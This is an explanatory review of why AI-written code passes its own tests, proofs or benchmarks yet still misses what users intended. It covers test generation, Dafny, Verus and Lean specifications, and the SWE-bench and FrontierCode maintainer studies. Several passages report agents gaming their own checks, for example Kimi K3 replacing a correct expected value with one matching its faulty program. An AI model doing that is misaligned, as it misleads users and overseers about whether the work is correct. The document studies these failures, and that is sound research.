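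The table supports the idea of a shared misreading less than the headline result does. A third of the defects, those in the first row, were lapses. The model had put the requirement in its plan, so it had presumably understood it, but it then failed to implement or test it. Only one defect in each column involved a test that repeated the program's wrong logic outright. The rows for omitted requirements and output formats fit the idea better. The labels are also the researchers' own, and the researchers didn't keep the original versions that would show how often two people agreed.

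Query 4 shows that test data can hide a mistake. It selects customers by comparing how their spending changed between two years. The reference calculates spending from `ss_ext_list_price`, the list price multiplied by the quantity sold. The model used `ss_list_price`, the price of a single unit, but all 10 audited tests still passed.

Liu and colleagues later generated new programs for ten hand-picked tasks, including this one. The audit repaired some faulty test data for query 4 but kept the wrong price, and all 13 tests passed. The test data was so simple that both formulas gave the same ratios. If a customer buys one item at $10 in the first year and one at $20 in the second, for example, spending doubles by either formula. A test with six items at $10 and then two at $20 would have failed, because the unit price still doubles but spending falls from $60 to $40.

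In query 47, the model made the opposite substitution. The reference adds up `ss_sales_price`, a unit price, and the model added up `ss_ext_sales_price`, which includes the quantity. Monthly sales came out about 50 times higher than in the reference, and all 16 tests passed in every pipeline. But most people would expect a monthly sales figure to include how many items a shop sold. The model misread the request only if the request named the column or otherwise made clear that quantities shouldn't count.

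None of the fresh programs matched the reference either, and 25 of the 30 passed their own tests. For query 5, the audit led the model to correct part of the calculation but also to introduce a faulty join between two tables. The program then met 40% of the requirements, down from 50%, but passed all 21 tests.

### Whether the reference asked for too much

Some of the mismatches were over details that weren't available to the model. In query 14a, a column was named `sum(sales)` in the reference, but the model named it `total_sales` and wrote tests that required that name. Of the 30 audited programs, 15 failed mainly on column names and three on the number of digits in a decimal type. Liu and colleagues accept that these 18 failures concern hidden details of the reference. Most users would not care about these details.

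The researchers therefore relaxed the comparison in stages, first ignoring column names, then converting numbers to a common type, and then sorting the rows. Only two programs differed from the reference in column names alone. A third appeared to match, but its output had changed between runs, from 100 rows to 94. The other 27 still failed.

This answers the objection about names, but it doesn't show that the model misread 27 requests. The relaxed comparison still enforced other hidden details, such as how subtotal rows represent missing values. It was also all-or-nothing, so a program that got one column wrong in an otherwise correct table scored the same as a useless program. On average, the audited programs met about four-fifths of the listed requirements.

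The figure of 100% false passes also reveals little about the tests. When no program is correct, every program that passes its tests is a false pass, however good or bad the tests are. Measuring whether passing makes correctness more likely would require some correct programs. The study also used a single model, which wrote one initial program per task, and its pipelines differed in several ways at once. Its results show that a model can revise until nearly everything passes without producing a single matching output, but they don't show how often that happens elsewhere.

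### What passing one's own tests predicts

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten coding agents 73 features to build in stages, with hidden tests after each stage. The agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

Many of these failures came from errors in earlier stages, but the agents' tests were hardly more informative when the previous stage had gone well. In that case, 70.2% of all stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 71.3% of those where the agent's own tests passed. The same was true of the best models. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of stages where its own tests passed and 68.1% of stages where they failed.

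The researchers also picked out 239 stages with no preceding failure in which the agent had tested every requirement and passed its own tests but still failed the hidden ones. They attributed 54.4% to wrong logic or a misread specification. In 34 of 60 such stages sampled, the specifications explicitly stated the first expected result that the code missed. That result followed from the specifications in 12 more and from the existing code in the other 14, so unfair hidden requirements don't explain these failures.

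*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes mistakes shared by the code and its tests from inadequate testing. It examines 249 engineering simulation programs that agents tested and submitted, but that then failed an independent check. Language models classified the reasons for the failures, and a program could have several.

| Weakness in the agent's testing | Failed programs |
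|---|---|
| Too few kinds of case | 73.1% |
| Checks too general to confirm the numbers | 70.3% |
| Code and expected results shared an error or unchecked assumption | 28.5% |
| Agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 12.0% |

In one case, the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property in its code and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected results for its tests. In another task, it had the correct expected value but, after seeing that its program gave a different result, replaced the value with a calculation that matched the program.

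Shared mistakes may matter more in short programs. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compared models' pass rates on a benchmark's real tests and on test cases the models generated. When a model chose only the inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, its pass rate was at most 5% higher than on the real tests. When the model also supplied the outputs, the difference reached 40%. These are maximums, not averages, but they suggest that wrong expected outputs can do more harm than poorly chosen inputs.

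Even a little information from outside the loop can help. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents series of 20 requests, each building on the agent's earlier code. The agents completed 51% of the series by themselves, and 59% when the researchers told them each time a request failed verification and allowed one repair. Starting again on the same code without that message didn't help.

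### Writing the expected results first

Liu and colleagues recommend writing the tests from the stated requirements before anyone looks at the program, then leaving them unchanged during revision. This would have stopped Kimi K3 from replacing its correct value.

Good evidence suggests that language models write worse tests when they are shown faulty code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) asked 11 models to write tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs, working from either the buggy or the corrected version. Of the tests written from the buggy version, 3.84% required the buggy behaviour, compared with 0.46% of those written from the corrected version. Only 2.98% caught the bug, compared with 8.51% for the corrected version. Models set to reason at length before answering were misled more often than the others.

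Zhao and colleagues then had each model describe what the buggy method was meant to do and write tests from that description, without the code in the prompt. The share of tests that caught the bug rose to 4.50%, and the share that passed only if the bug was present fell to 2.69%. When the prompt included both the code and the description, both shares barely changed.

Hiding the code isn't enough if the request is incomplete. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) kept the test-writing model the same and varied the information they gave it. The code came from short requests that omitted some rules, and 30 of the drafts had bugs.

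| What the test writer received | Buggy drafts caught |
|---|---|
| The short request | 0 of 30 |
| The short request, with twice as many tests allowed | 3 of 30 |
| The short request and an instruction to plan the tests first | 2 of 30 |
| The short request and an instruction to test edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| The full rules as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The full rules as a list, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

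The writer never saw the code in any of these conditions, so the improvement came from the full rules, which contained information about intent that the short request lacked. Rules that a model derived from the short request gave only part of the benefit. When told to test edge cases, the model guessed what should happen in them. On three trickier tasks, those tests rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests based on the full rules never did.

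The quality of the rules limits what this remedy can do. When Haeri and Ghelichi deleted the rules about invalid input, the tests caught only six of the 30 buggy drafts.

Having a different model do the testing is another way to keep the tests separate from the code. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them without seeing the source. The pair's estimated chance of three successes in three attempts was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra alone and 79.4% for Fable alone. But the models working alone couldn't run their code, so separation explains at most part of the gain. The tester also approved six programs out of 85 that failed the independent check. Two models can still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

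### Test data and mutations

Tests written in advance still need data that distinguishes the likely readings. Testing query 4 requires sales with different quantities, and testing a join between two tables requires some rows that have no match.

Adding more tests that share the code's misreading doesn't help. *VerifierBench* (2026) had agents write programs that judge whether a solution to a task is acceptable, and examined 16 programs that imposed a condition the task didn't justify. For eight of them, the agent had tried its program only on solutions that already met the condition. Some of these programs, for example, restricted which files a fix could change, and every sample fix stayed within those files.

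Mutation testing can find such blind spots. A tool makes a small deliberate change to the program, called a mutation, and reruns the tests. If they still pass, they can't detect that change. *SWE Atlas* (2026) scores models' tests partly this way, and reports that better models wrote fewer tests but their tests caught more of the broken code.

Replacing the unit price with the extended price in query 4 would have left the tests passing, which would have shown that the data were not enough to distinguish the two. Someone would still have to decide which price the user meant.

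Mutation testing can mislead when a test repeats the code's misreading. In the example of removing duplicates, a mutation might produce the function the user wanted, which returns [1, 2] for [1, 1, 2]. The test expects [2], so it fails, and the tool counts the failure as a success for the test. A high mutation score shows that tests are sensitive to changes in the code, but the results they expect may still be wrong.

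### Letting the tests vote

If a model writes many programs and many tests, comparing the tests with one another may reveal the bad ones. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets aside one test at a time and ranks the programs by how well they do on the rest. The held-out test gets more weight if the programs that pass it tend to rank highly.

Let δ be the share of correct programs that pass a test minus the share of incorrect ones that do. A useful test has a positive δ, and a misleading one has a negative δ. Nobody can calculate δ without knowing which programs are correct. But let *a* be the chance that a program passing the held-out test ranks above one failing it, with ties counting as half. Sun and colleagues prove that, on average,

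*a* − ½ = *c*δ,

where *c* is positive as long as the other tests rank correct programs above incorrect ones more often than not. The proof assumes that, among programs of equal correctness, results on different tests are independent.

The older GPT-3.5-Turbo generated about 200 programs and 500 tests for each HumanEval+ problem. The better of the two methods picked a correct program first on 74.4% of problems, compared with 69.5% when all tests counted equally and 58.8% when a program was picked at random.

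A misreading shared by most of the tests undermines this method. The other tests then rank incorrect programs above correct ones, so *c* becomes negative. A misleading test also has a negative δ, so *c*δ is positive and the method gives that test more weight. The few tests that match the user's intent appear unreliable. On the 14 MBPP benchmark problems where the average test was most misleading, no voting method picked a correct program more than once.

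## Proofs that establish less than the user asked for

Formal verification means proving that code meets a specification written in logic, for every permitted input. Tools such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Lean check the proofs by machine. But they have nothing to compare the specification with, so they can accept a proof even when the specification is wrong or nearly empty.

### The largest number, specified three ways

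A specification usually has two parts. The *precondition* is what must be true of the input, and the *postcondition* is what must then be true of the output. For a program *C* with precondition *P* and postcondition *Q*, the claim to prove is that for every input *x*, if *P*(*x*) is true, then *Q*(*x*, *C*(*x*)) is true. Dafny marks preconditions with `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`. It turns the claim into logical formulas and accepts the program if an automatic solver can prove them all.

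Suppose a user asks for the largest number in a list, and a model writes a method that ignores the list:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The precondition rules out the empty list, which has no largest number. The method has no postcondition, so Dafny accepts it without proving anything about the result.

Now suppose the model adds `ensures result >= 0`. Dafny accepts this too, because 0 is not negative, even though the method returns 0 instead of 7 for [5, 3, 7]. Vempaty and colleagues use much the same example. The new postcondition would also make Dafny reject a correct method, because the largest number in [-3, -1] is -1.

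An adequate specification needs two clauses:

```dafny
  ensures result in nums
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= result
```

A specification for a method that returns the largest number in a list must require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. Without the first requirement, a method could return one more than the largest number and still be proved correct. Without the second, it could return the first number in the list.

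| Postcondition | Method that always returns 0 | Correct method |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepted | Accepted |
| `result >= 0` | Accepted | Rejected |
| Both clauses | Rejected | Accepted, given a loop invariant |

A loop invariant is a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. Here, the invariant would be that `result` is in the list and at least as large as every number examined so far. Dafny often can't infer invariants automatically, so whoever writes the proof has to supply them.

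A bad precondition can also make a proof worthless. `requires false` permits no inputs, so any postcondition is trivially true. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, wrote a specification to show that postcondition tests can miss this fault. It scored 100% on those tests but accepted none of the inputs the program was supposed to handle. They did not measure how often models make this mistake.

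### Accepted by Dafny, but with no postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues distinguish three properties of a verified program: whether the checker accepts it, whether its postcondition refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures the user's request.

They measure the second property in pipelines that keep the specification and the code in separate files. A short script checks whether at least one `ensures` clause uses a condition or function defined in the specification file, such as `MaxCorrect(nums, result)`. They ran it on their reproduction of a pipeline by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), in which a model writes Dafny code to be translated into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each problem.

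| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs tied to a named specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The prompt probably explains much of this. Its worked example has no postcondition and puts the expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. For most of these programs, Dafny's acceptance therefore meant that the code would finish and avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list, but not that its answers were right. The evidence that most answers were right came from the standard tests, which 92.6% of the HumanEval programs passed.

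The 1.9% figure exaggerates the problem, because a specification can be meaningful without the tie. The adequate version of `Max` would fail the script's check because its two clauses are written directly in the method. The version with `result >= 0` would pass if the model moved that condition into the specification file and called it `MaxCorrect`. The 5.3% figure better indicates how many of the proofs could have established anything about the output, though some of those postconditions may have been weak too.

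The researchers' own pipeline, VCG, rejects any component that lacks the tie. Its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests 11.48% of the time on MBPP-Rust and 14.82% of the time on VeriContest's LeetCode problems.

A weak specification is one possible cause of these failures. VCG writes and verifies its programs in Dafny, so translating them into Rust could also have introduced errors. The code that passes test inputs to the program could be faulty, or the components could each be correct but fit together badly. A program could also run out of time, or the hidden test could be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues did not work out how many failures each cause explains.

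Hidden tests can also miss a bad specification when the code is correct. The other 1,316 verified VeriContest programs passed their hidden tests, but only 535 (41%) also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which examine the specification directly. The code and proofs had already passed, so most of the remaining 781 probably had a faulty precondition or postcondition.

### Running a postcondition on wrong answers

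In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,006 programming-competition problems, each with a specification, a Rust solution and a proof. To test the postconditions, they built Post2Exe, a tool that turns a postcondition into an ordinary program. The program takes an input and a proposed answer, and returns true if the answer satisfies the postcondition. For example, a condition on every item in a list can become a loop over the list.

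The researchers then run this program on right and wrong answers. If the task is to find the largest number in [5, 3, 7], the program should return true for 7 and false for 0. A postcondition that rejects 7 is wrong, and one that accepts 0 is incomplete. The postcondition `result >= 0` accepts both, so it is incomplete.

The right answers come from the verified solution. Most of the wrong ones come from broken copies of it, some written by a language model to contain plausible mistakes and others made by small automatic edits. The rest are altered right answers, for example with 1 added to a number or a list reversed. The median problem has 2,610 wrong answers.

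In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or [-1, -1] if the number is absent. The original postcondition had rules for results of -1 and for results of 0 or more, but none for other negative numbers, so it accepted [-9, -8].

Post2Exe could convert 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and 60 of those (7.0%) were incomplete. Experts had already reviewed the specifications by hand and missed all 60. Reviewers found another 13 incomplete postconditions among the 152 that Post2Exe couldn't convert. Post2Exe can also miss faults because it tries only a finite number of wrong answers.

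Nair and colleagues found a similar fault in CLEVER, a benchmark of Lean programs. The reference specification for the area of a triangle with base *a* and height *h* contains this condition:

```lean
a = 0 → result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → (2 * result) / a = h)
```

The first arrow applies to everything after it, so the whole condition is true whenever *a* is not 0. A program could give the area of a triangle with base 2 and height 3 as 999 and still satisfy the condition. Putting brackets around `a = 0 → result = 0` would fix this, but Lean accepts the condition with or without them.

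Xie and colleagues also had ten models write specifications, code and proofs, with one attempt at each task.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Code from the description | 97.51% | 95.43% |
| Specification from the description | 57.16% | 27.24% |
| Proof, given the code and specification | 13.82% | 12.52% |
| All three from the description | 6.76% | 3.58% |

Many of the failed specifications contained syntax errors, which are weak evidence of whether the model understood the problem. Among the specifications without syntax errors, about 83% of GPT-5.5's were right, compared with 42% of Opus 4.7's.

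On the problem about first and last positions, Opus 4.7 wrote a correct search that passed every test and a proof that Verus accepted. But the only postcondition was `result.len() == 2`, so the proof established only that the answer contained two numbers.

The proof scores are out of date. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark's code and specifications into Lean in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems, at a median cost of $1.20 each. Unlike the models in the table, it could retry after errors. Proof is therefore no longer the bottleneck on this benchmark when somebody supplies the specification, so the quality of the specification matters more.

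### Specifications that copy the code

A model that sees the code while writing a specification can describe what the code does instead of what the user asked for. Tests written from faulty code have the same weakness. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in specifications for 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs. Three models received each program and its description, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification for a proof checker to test the program against.

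A good specification should pass for a correct program and fail for an incorrect one. The three models' specifications passed for 18.5% of the correct programs and 6.8% of the incorrect ones. GPT-5.5 did better, with 25.2% and 3.7%. Of the 462 specifications that passed across all three models, 185 (40%) were for incorrect programs, partly because the benchmark has nearly two incorrect programs for every correct one.

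Wang and colleagues classified 111 of those 185 specifications as misled by the code and 74 as too weak to expose the bug. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a specification that failed for the right reason. That share may be an underestimate for GPT-5.5, since the automatic classification couldn't handle many of the model's more complex specifications.

Specifications for correct programs were less likely to pass when the model writing them saw the problem description. One problem defines a growing diamond of cells step by step and asks how many cells it has at step *n*. The program returns 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it wrote that formula as the postcondition, and the checker proved it immediately. When it also saw the description, it wrote a specification that followed the step-by-step definition, and the checker couldn't complete the proof.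 The second specification is closer to what the user asked for. The first would have passed just as easily if the code and the specification had shared the same wrong formula. Scoring specifications by pass rate can therefore reward those that repeat the code.

### Building a specification from the request

Models can also write weak specifications without copying the code. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of `assert len(intervals) >= 0`, which is true of any list. The paper tested conditions that an older model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wrote for points inside programs. The conditions scored 0.89 for valid syntax and 0.63 for correctness, but only 0.26 for completeness, which measures whether they reject buggy versions of the program.

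*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, a system meant to prevent this. A model first splits the request into separate requirements. For "find the most frequent element", the requirements are that the list isn't empty, that no element is more frequent than the answer, and that ties are resolved by a given rule. The model then writes tests for each requirement, including wrong answers and invalid inputs that the specification should reject, and records which requirement each test covers.

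Next, the model writes a specification in Lean, and VeriSpecGen checks it against the tests. In the example, the first draft accepted 2 as the answer for [1, 2], which the rule for ties excludes. The failed test was linked to that rule, so the model revised only the corresponding clause. Once all the tests pass, the model tries to generate new ones that the specification would fail.

VeriSpecGen raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the 189 problems of the VERINA benchmark from 59.0% to 86.6%. The 59.0% came from single attempts, while VeriSpecGen allowed up to 25 rounds of revision, so it is fairer to compare versions with the same number of rounds.

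| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| Revision based on the model's own judgment | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Revision based on tests, without separate requirements | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| VeriSpecGen without the final search for new tests | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| Full VeriSpecGen | 86.6% | 50.3% |

Tests alone made the weaker model worse. It seems to have been unable to use a failed test without being told which requirement the test belonged to.

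VeriSpecGen still depends on the model's reading of the request. The expected answers in its tests come from a reference program, which a language model wrote in this experiment. Ye and colleagues use the program only to supply these answers and never copy its logic into the specification. But if the program breaks ties the wrong way, the tests will require the wrong answer. The system also can't add a requirement that the user left out and the model didn't think of.

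### Theorems with a missing condition

Mathematicians use Lean to check proofs of theorems, and they face the same problem when they translate a theorem from ordinary language. Take the statement that if *x* is greater than 1, its square is greater than *x*:

```lean
theorem square_larger (x : ℝ) (h : 1 < x) : x < x ^ 2 := by sorry
```

In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so Lean can check whether a statement is well formed before anyone proves it. If a model leaves out the hypothesis `(h : 1 < x)`, the statement still passes this check but is false, since the square of ½ is ¼.

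Leaving out part of the conclusion makes a theorem too easy to prove. "The smallest positive whole number whose square exceeds 30 is 6" might become "some positive whole number has a square that exceeds 30", which anyone can prove by choosing 100.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 398 machine-confirmable faults in 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, including false statements and theorems with contradictory conditions. One problem about repeating patterns required that no number smaller than *N* be a period of the pattern. But the definition allowed 0 as a period of any pattern, so no pattern could meet the condition. The theorem was therefore trivially true, just as a program with the precondition `requires false` trivially meets its specification.

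A missing condition doesn't always make a theorem false. Another example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues is a linear algebra exercise about a finite-dimensional space, whose Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The result also holds for infinite-dimensional spaces under the usual axioms, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the condition as necessary. The Lean version is therefore true and more general, but proving it may require methods that the exercise didn't call for.

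### Better at compiling, not much better at meaning

Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) tested in *SAGE* whether feedback can fix such translations. Their system, Sage, translates a problem into Lean in four steps, then revises the result using Lean's error messages and a language model's check for missing, wrong or extra conditions. They ran it on 300 competition problems with Qwen3.6-27B, and a different model judged whether each statement Lean accepted was faithful to the original problem.

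| Feedback | Accepted by Lean | Accepted and faithful | Faithful share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a worked solution** | | | |
| None | 68.0% | 52.7% | 78% |
| Lean's errors | 95.0% | 75.0% | 79% |
| Lean's errors and critique (Sage) | 96.0% | 77.3% | 81% |
| **Without a solution** | | | |
| None | 62.0% | 29.7% | 48% |
| Lean's errors | 95.7% | 42.7% | 45% |
| Lean's errors and critique (Sage) | 94.7% | 50.3% | 53% |

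As with documentation for Terraform code, feedback about validity produced many more valid outputs but hardly changed the share that matched the intent. The critique helped more when the model had no worked solution. Sage stops revising when its own critic approves, and by that critic's standard 93.7% of the statements with a worked solution were faithful. The separate judge's figure of 77.3% is more trustworthy because Sage's revisions weren't aimed at passing that judge.

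Nearly all of these problems ask for an answer, as in "find the smallest *n*", and a question can't be true or false. A translator without the solution can either guess the answer and put it in the theorem, or write only that some number with the required property exists. When the model translated in one step and revised with the same feedback, it put a guessed answer in 70.9% of its statements, compared with 2.7% for Sage. The one-step version still scored higher, 55.3% against 50.3%, but Hirtz and colleagues found that the judge often marked Sage down for leaving the answer out, so the comparison is probably unfair to Sage.

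Neither form quite captures the question. A theorem that includes a wrong guess is false, and a proof that some number exists may not identify that number, as Hirtz and colleagues acknowledge.

Sage produced an accepted and faithful statement on the first attempt for 60.0% of 175 International Mathematical Olympiad problems that nobody had yet translated into Lean. Given four attempts, it succeeded at least once on 87.4% of the problems, compared with 19.4% for Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a model trained specifically for this task.

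Newer models make far fewer translation errors. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 87.2% of the agent's translations, but two language-model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that Lean accepted and the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

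With GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted in a single attempt. The judge rejected 54 of the two models' translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed those 54 and found only four real errors, though Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work. The review didn't cover the accepted translations. In human audits of two earlier systems, about 4% of accepted translations were unfaithful.

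## Repository changes that pass their tests and still fall short

Programmers spend much of their time changing existing projects, and the person who requests a change often isn't the one who will maintain the code. A model's change can pass all of a project's tests even though the project's developers would reject it.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

The best-known benchmark of such changes, *SWE-bench* (2023), has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or feature request that a human developer has since resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the human fix, then writes a patch, a set of edits to the project's files.

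*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reproduces one of these tasks, which concerns a misleading error message in astropy, a library for astronomers. In the test, a property called `prop` refers to an attribute, `random_attr`, that doesn't exist. The library used to report `prop` as missing, and the test requires the message to name `random_attr` instead.

The issue counts as resolved only if the agent's patch meets two conditions. It must pass a test that failed before the human fix and passed after it, which the agent doesn't see in advance. Tests that passed both before and after the human fix must also still pass, which guards against patches that break something else.

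*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains that some of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or tests that were too specific. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators therefore published SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 tasks.

### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge into the code. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. GPT-5 and four Claude models wrote the patches, and the newest of the Claude models was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

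Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers weren't told who or what had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR treats this rate as a measure of how noisy or strict the reviews were, and divides each model's merge rate by it. A model with a 34% merge rate therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

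On average, the models' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests, or 24.2 points below after adjustment. These two figures imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 23%. With the tests as the first gate and the maintainers as the intent check, about 39% of the patches that passed the first also passed the second, or 58% after adjustment. In METR's summary, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

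The adjustment depends on only 47 patches, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for the uncertainty this adds. With so few patches, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap could therefore range from 15 to 29 points, so it is much more certain that a gap exists than how large it is.

| Data | Gap between tests and merges | How much more slowly merges rose, per year (standard error) |
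|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 points | 9.6 points (5.5) |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release, adjusted | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap between test scores and merge rates appears in every row, but METR says there is only weak evidence that merge rates are rising more slowly. They rose more slowly than test scores in two of the projects but faster in scikit-learn, and leaving out GPT-5 more than halves the overall difference.

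The blog Entropic Thoughts argued from METR's data that models had not improved at programming for over a year. A flat line fitted the later merge rates slightly better than a rising one, with an error score of 0.0100 against 0.0129. But the data cover five models, too few to establish a plateau. Counting merges also misses some kinds of progress. For example, Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures involved only code quality.

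METR's most important caveat is that the agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to reviews. Human developers usually can, and a request for changes is often a step towards a merge. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects better prompts to fix many of the problems.

The reviews were also somewhat artificial. The issues were old, and the maintainers had no automated checks to consult and might have recognised the human patches. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents, since maintainers normally expect a fix to include tests.

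### Wrong behaviour and poor style

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Quality problems included verbosity and ignoring the project's conventions.

A patch that leaves the bug in place or creates a new one is a false pass on any definition of intent. Whether a poor-quality patch is also a false pass depends on who the user is. The person who reported astropy's error message wants a correct message and may never read the patch. A maintainer also wants code that other people can understand and change for years.

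If the user is the project's maintainer, many conventions are requirements that the agent can infer from the surrounding code. If the user is the person who reported the bug, rejecting a working fix for its style is a false failure. SWE-bench gives the agent only the report and the project, so neither reading is obviously right. It would be most informative to report two conversion rates, one that counts only wrong behaviour as failure and one that also counts poor quality.

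The maintainers in METR's study also rated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to being mergeable. In a rough calculation from METR's published totals, counting a rating of at least 80% as success reduces the unadjusted gap from 34.9 points to 23.8. So about a third of the gap came from patches that needed only a little more work. Minor objections to style can't explain all of the rest, although a badly organised patch could also have received a low rating.

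*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tries to apply maintainers' standards without live reviewers. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, each with a list of criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", which a patch must meet to be merged, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Failing the others, such as readability, only lowers the score. Blockers can concern the design of the code or the number of files changed, as well as the code's behaviour.

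One task is to write a single function that handles all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the other lines directly. Users would see the same text either way, but if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, the extra lines would still go to the old place. The patch failed a blocker. Lu and colleagues present this as a fault in otherwise correct code, but the request was to put *all* warnings through the function, so some rejections that appear to be about style are failures to do what the user asked.

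### Newer models and actual merges

FrontierCode also has results for newer models. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October, maintainers added more thoroughness criteria, which cover requirements the agent is expected to infer. For example, if a request describes a bug in one function and a similar function has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
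|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for quality, so these scores are not merge rates. Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker on at least 45.5% of attempts, and probably more. The newer tasks need larger changes, averaging 89% more lines of code, so thoroughness may not be the only reason for the lower scores. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin and may benefit from showing that ordinary benchmarks miss something. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page lists the earlier version's results but takes them from Cognition, so it isn't an independent test.

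Records of real projects show that a merge is also an imperfect sign that a change does what was intended. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes for slow code that coding agents wrote and maintainers merged. Only 18 delivered the promised improvement on the main workload, and nine made no significant difference or made the program slower. Nearly half also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests did not cover.

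Maintainers sometimes overlook poor quality as well. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of agents' proposals to reorganise existing code. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for style and likely errors, though they often removed old ones too.

A rejection may also have little to do with the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 bug fixes by five agents. Some stayed unmerged because of failing tests or incomplete work, and others because of timing or the project's procedures. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Roy (2026) surveyed 239 people who had reviewed code. Their willingness to review an AI-written change depended partly on whether a person would explain it, answer questions and take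 responsibility for it afterwards.

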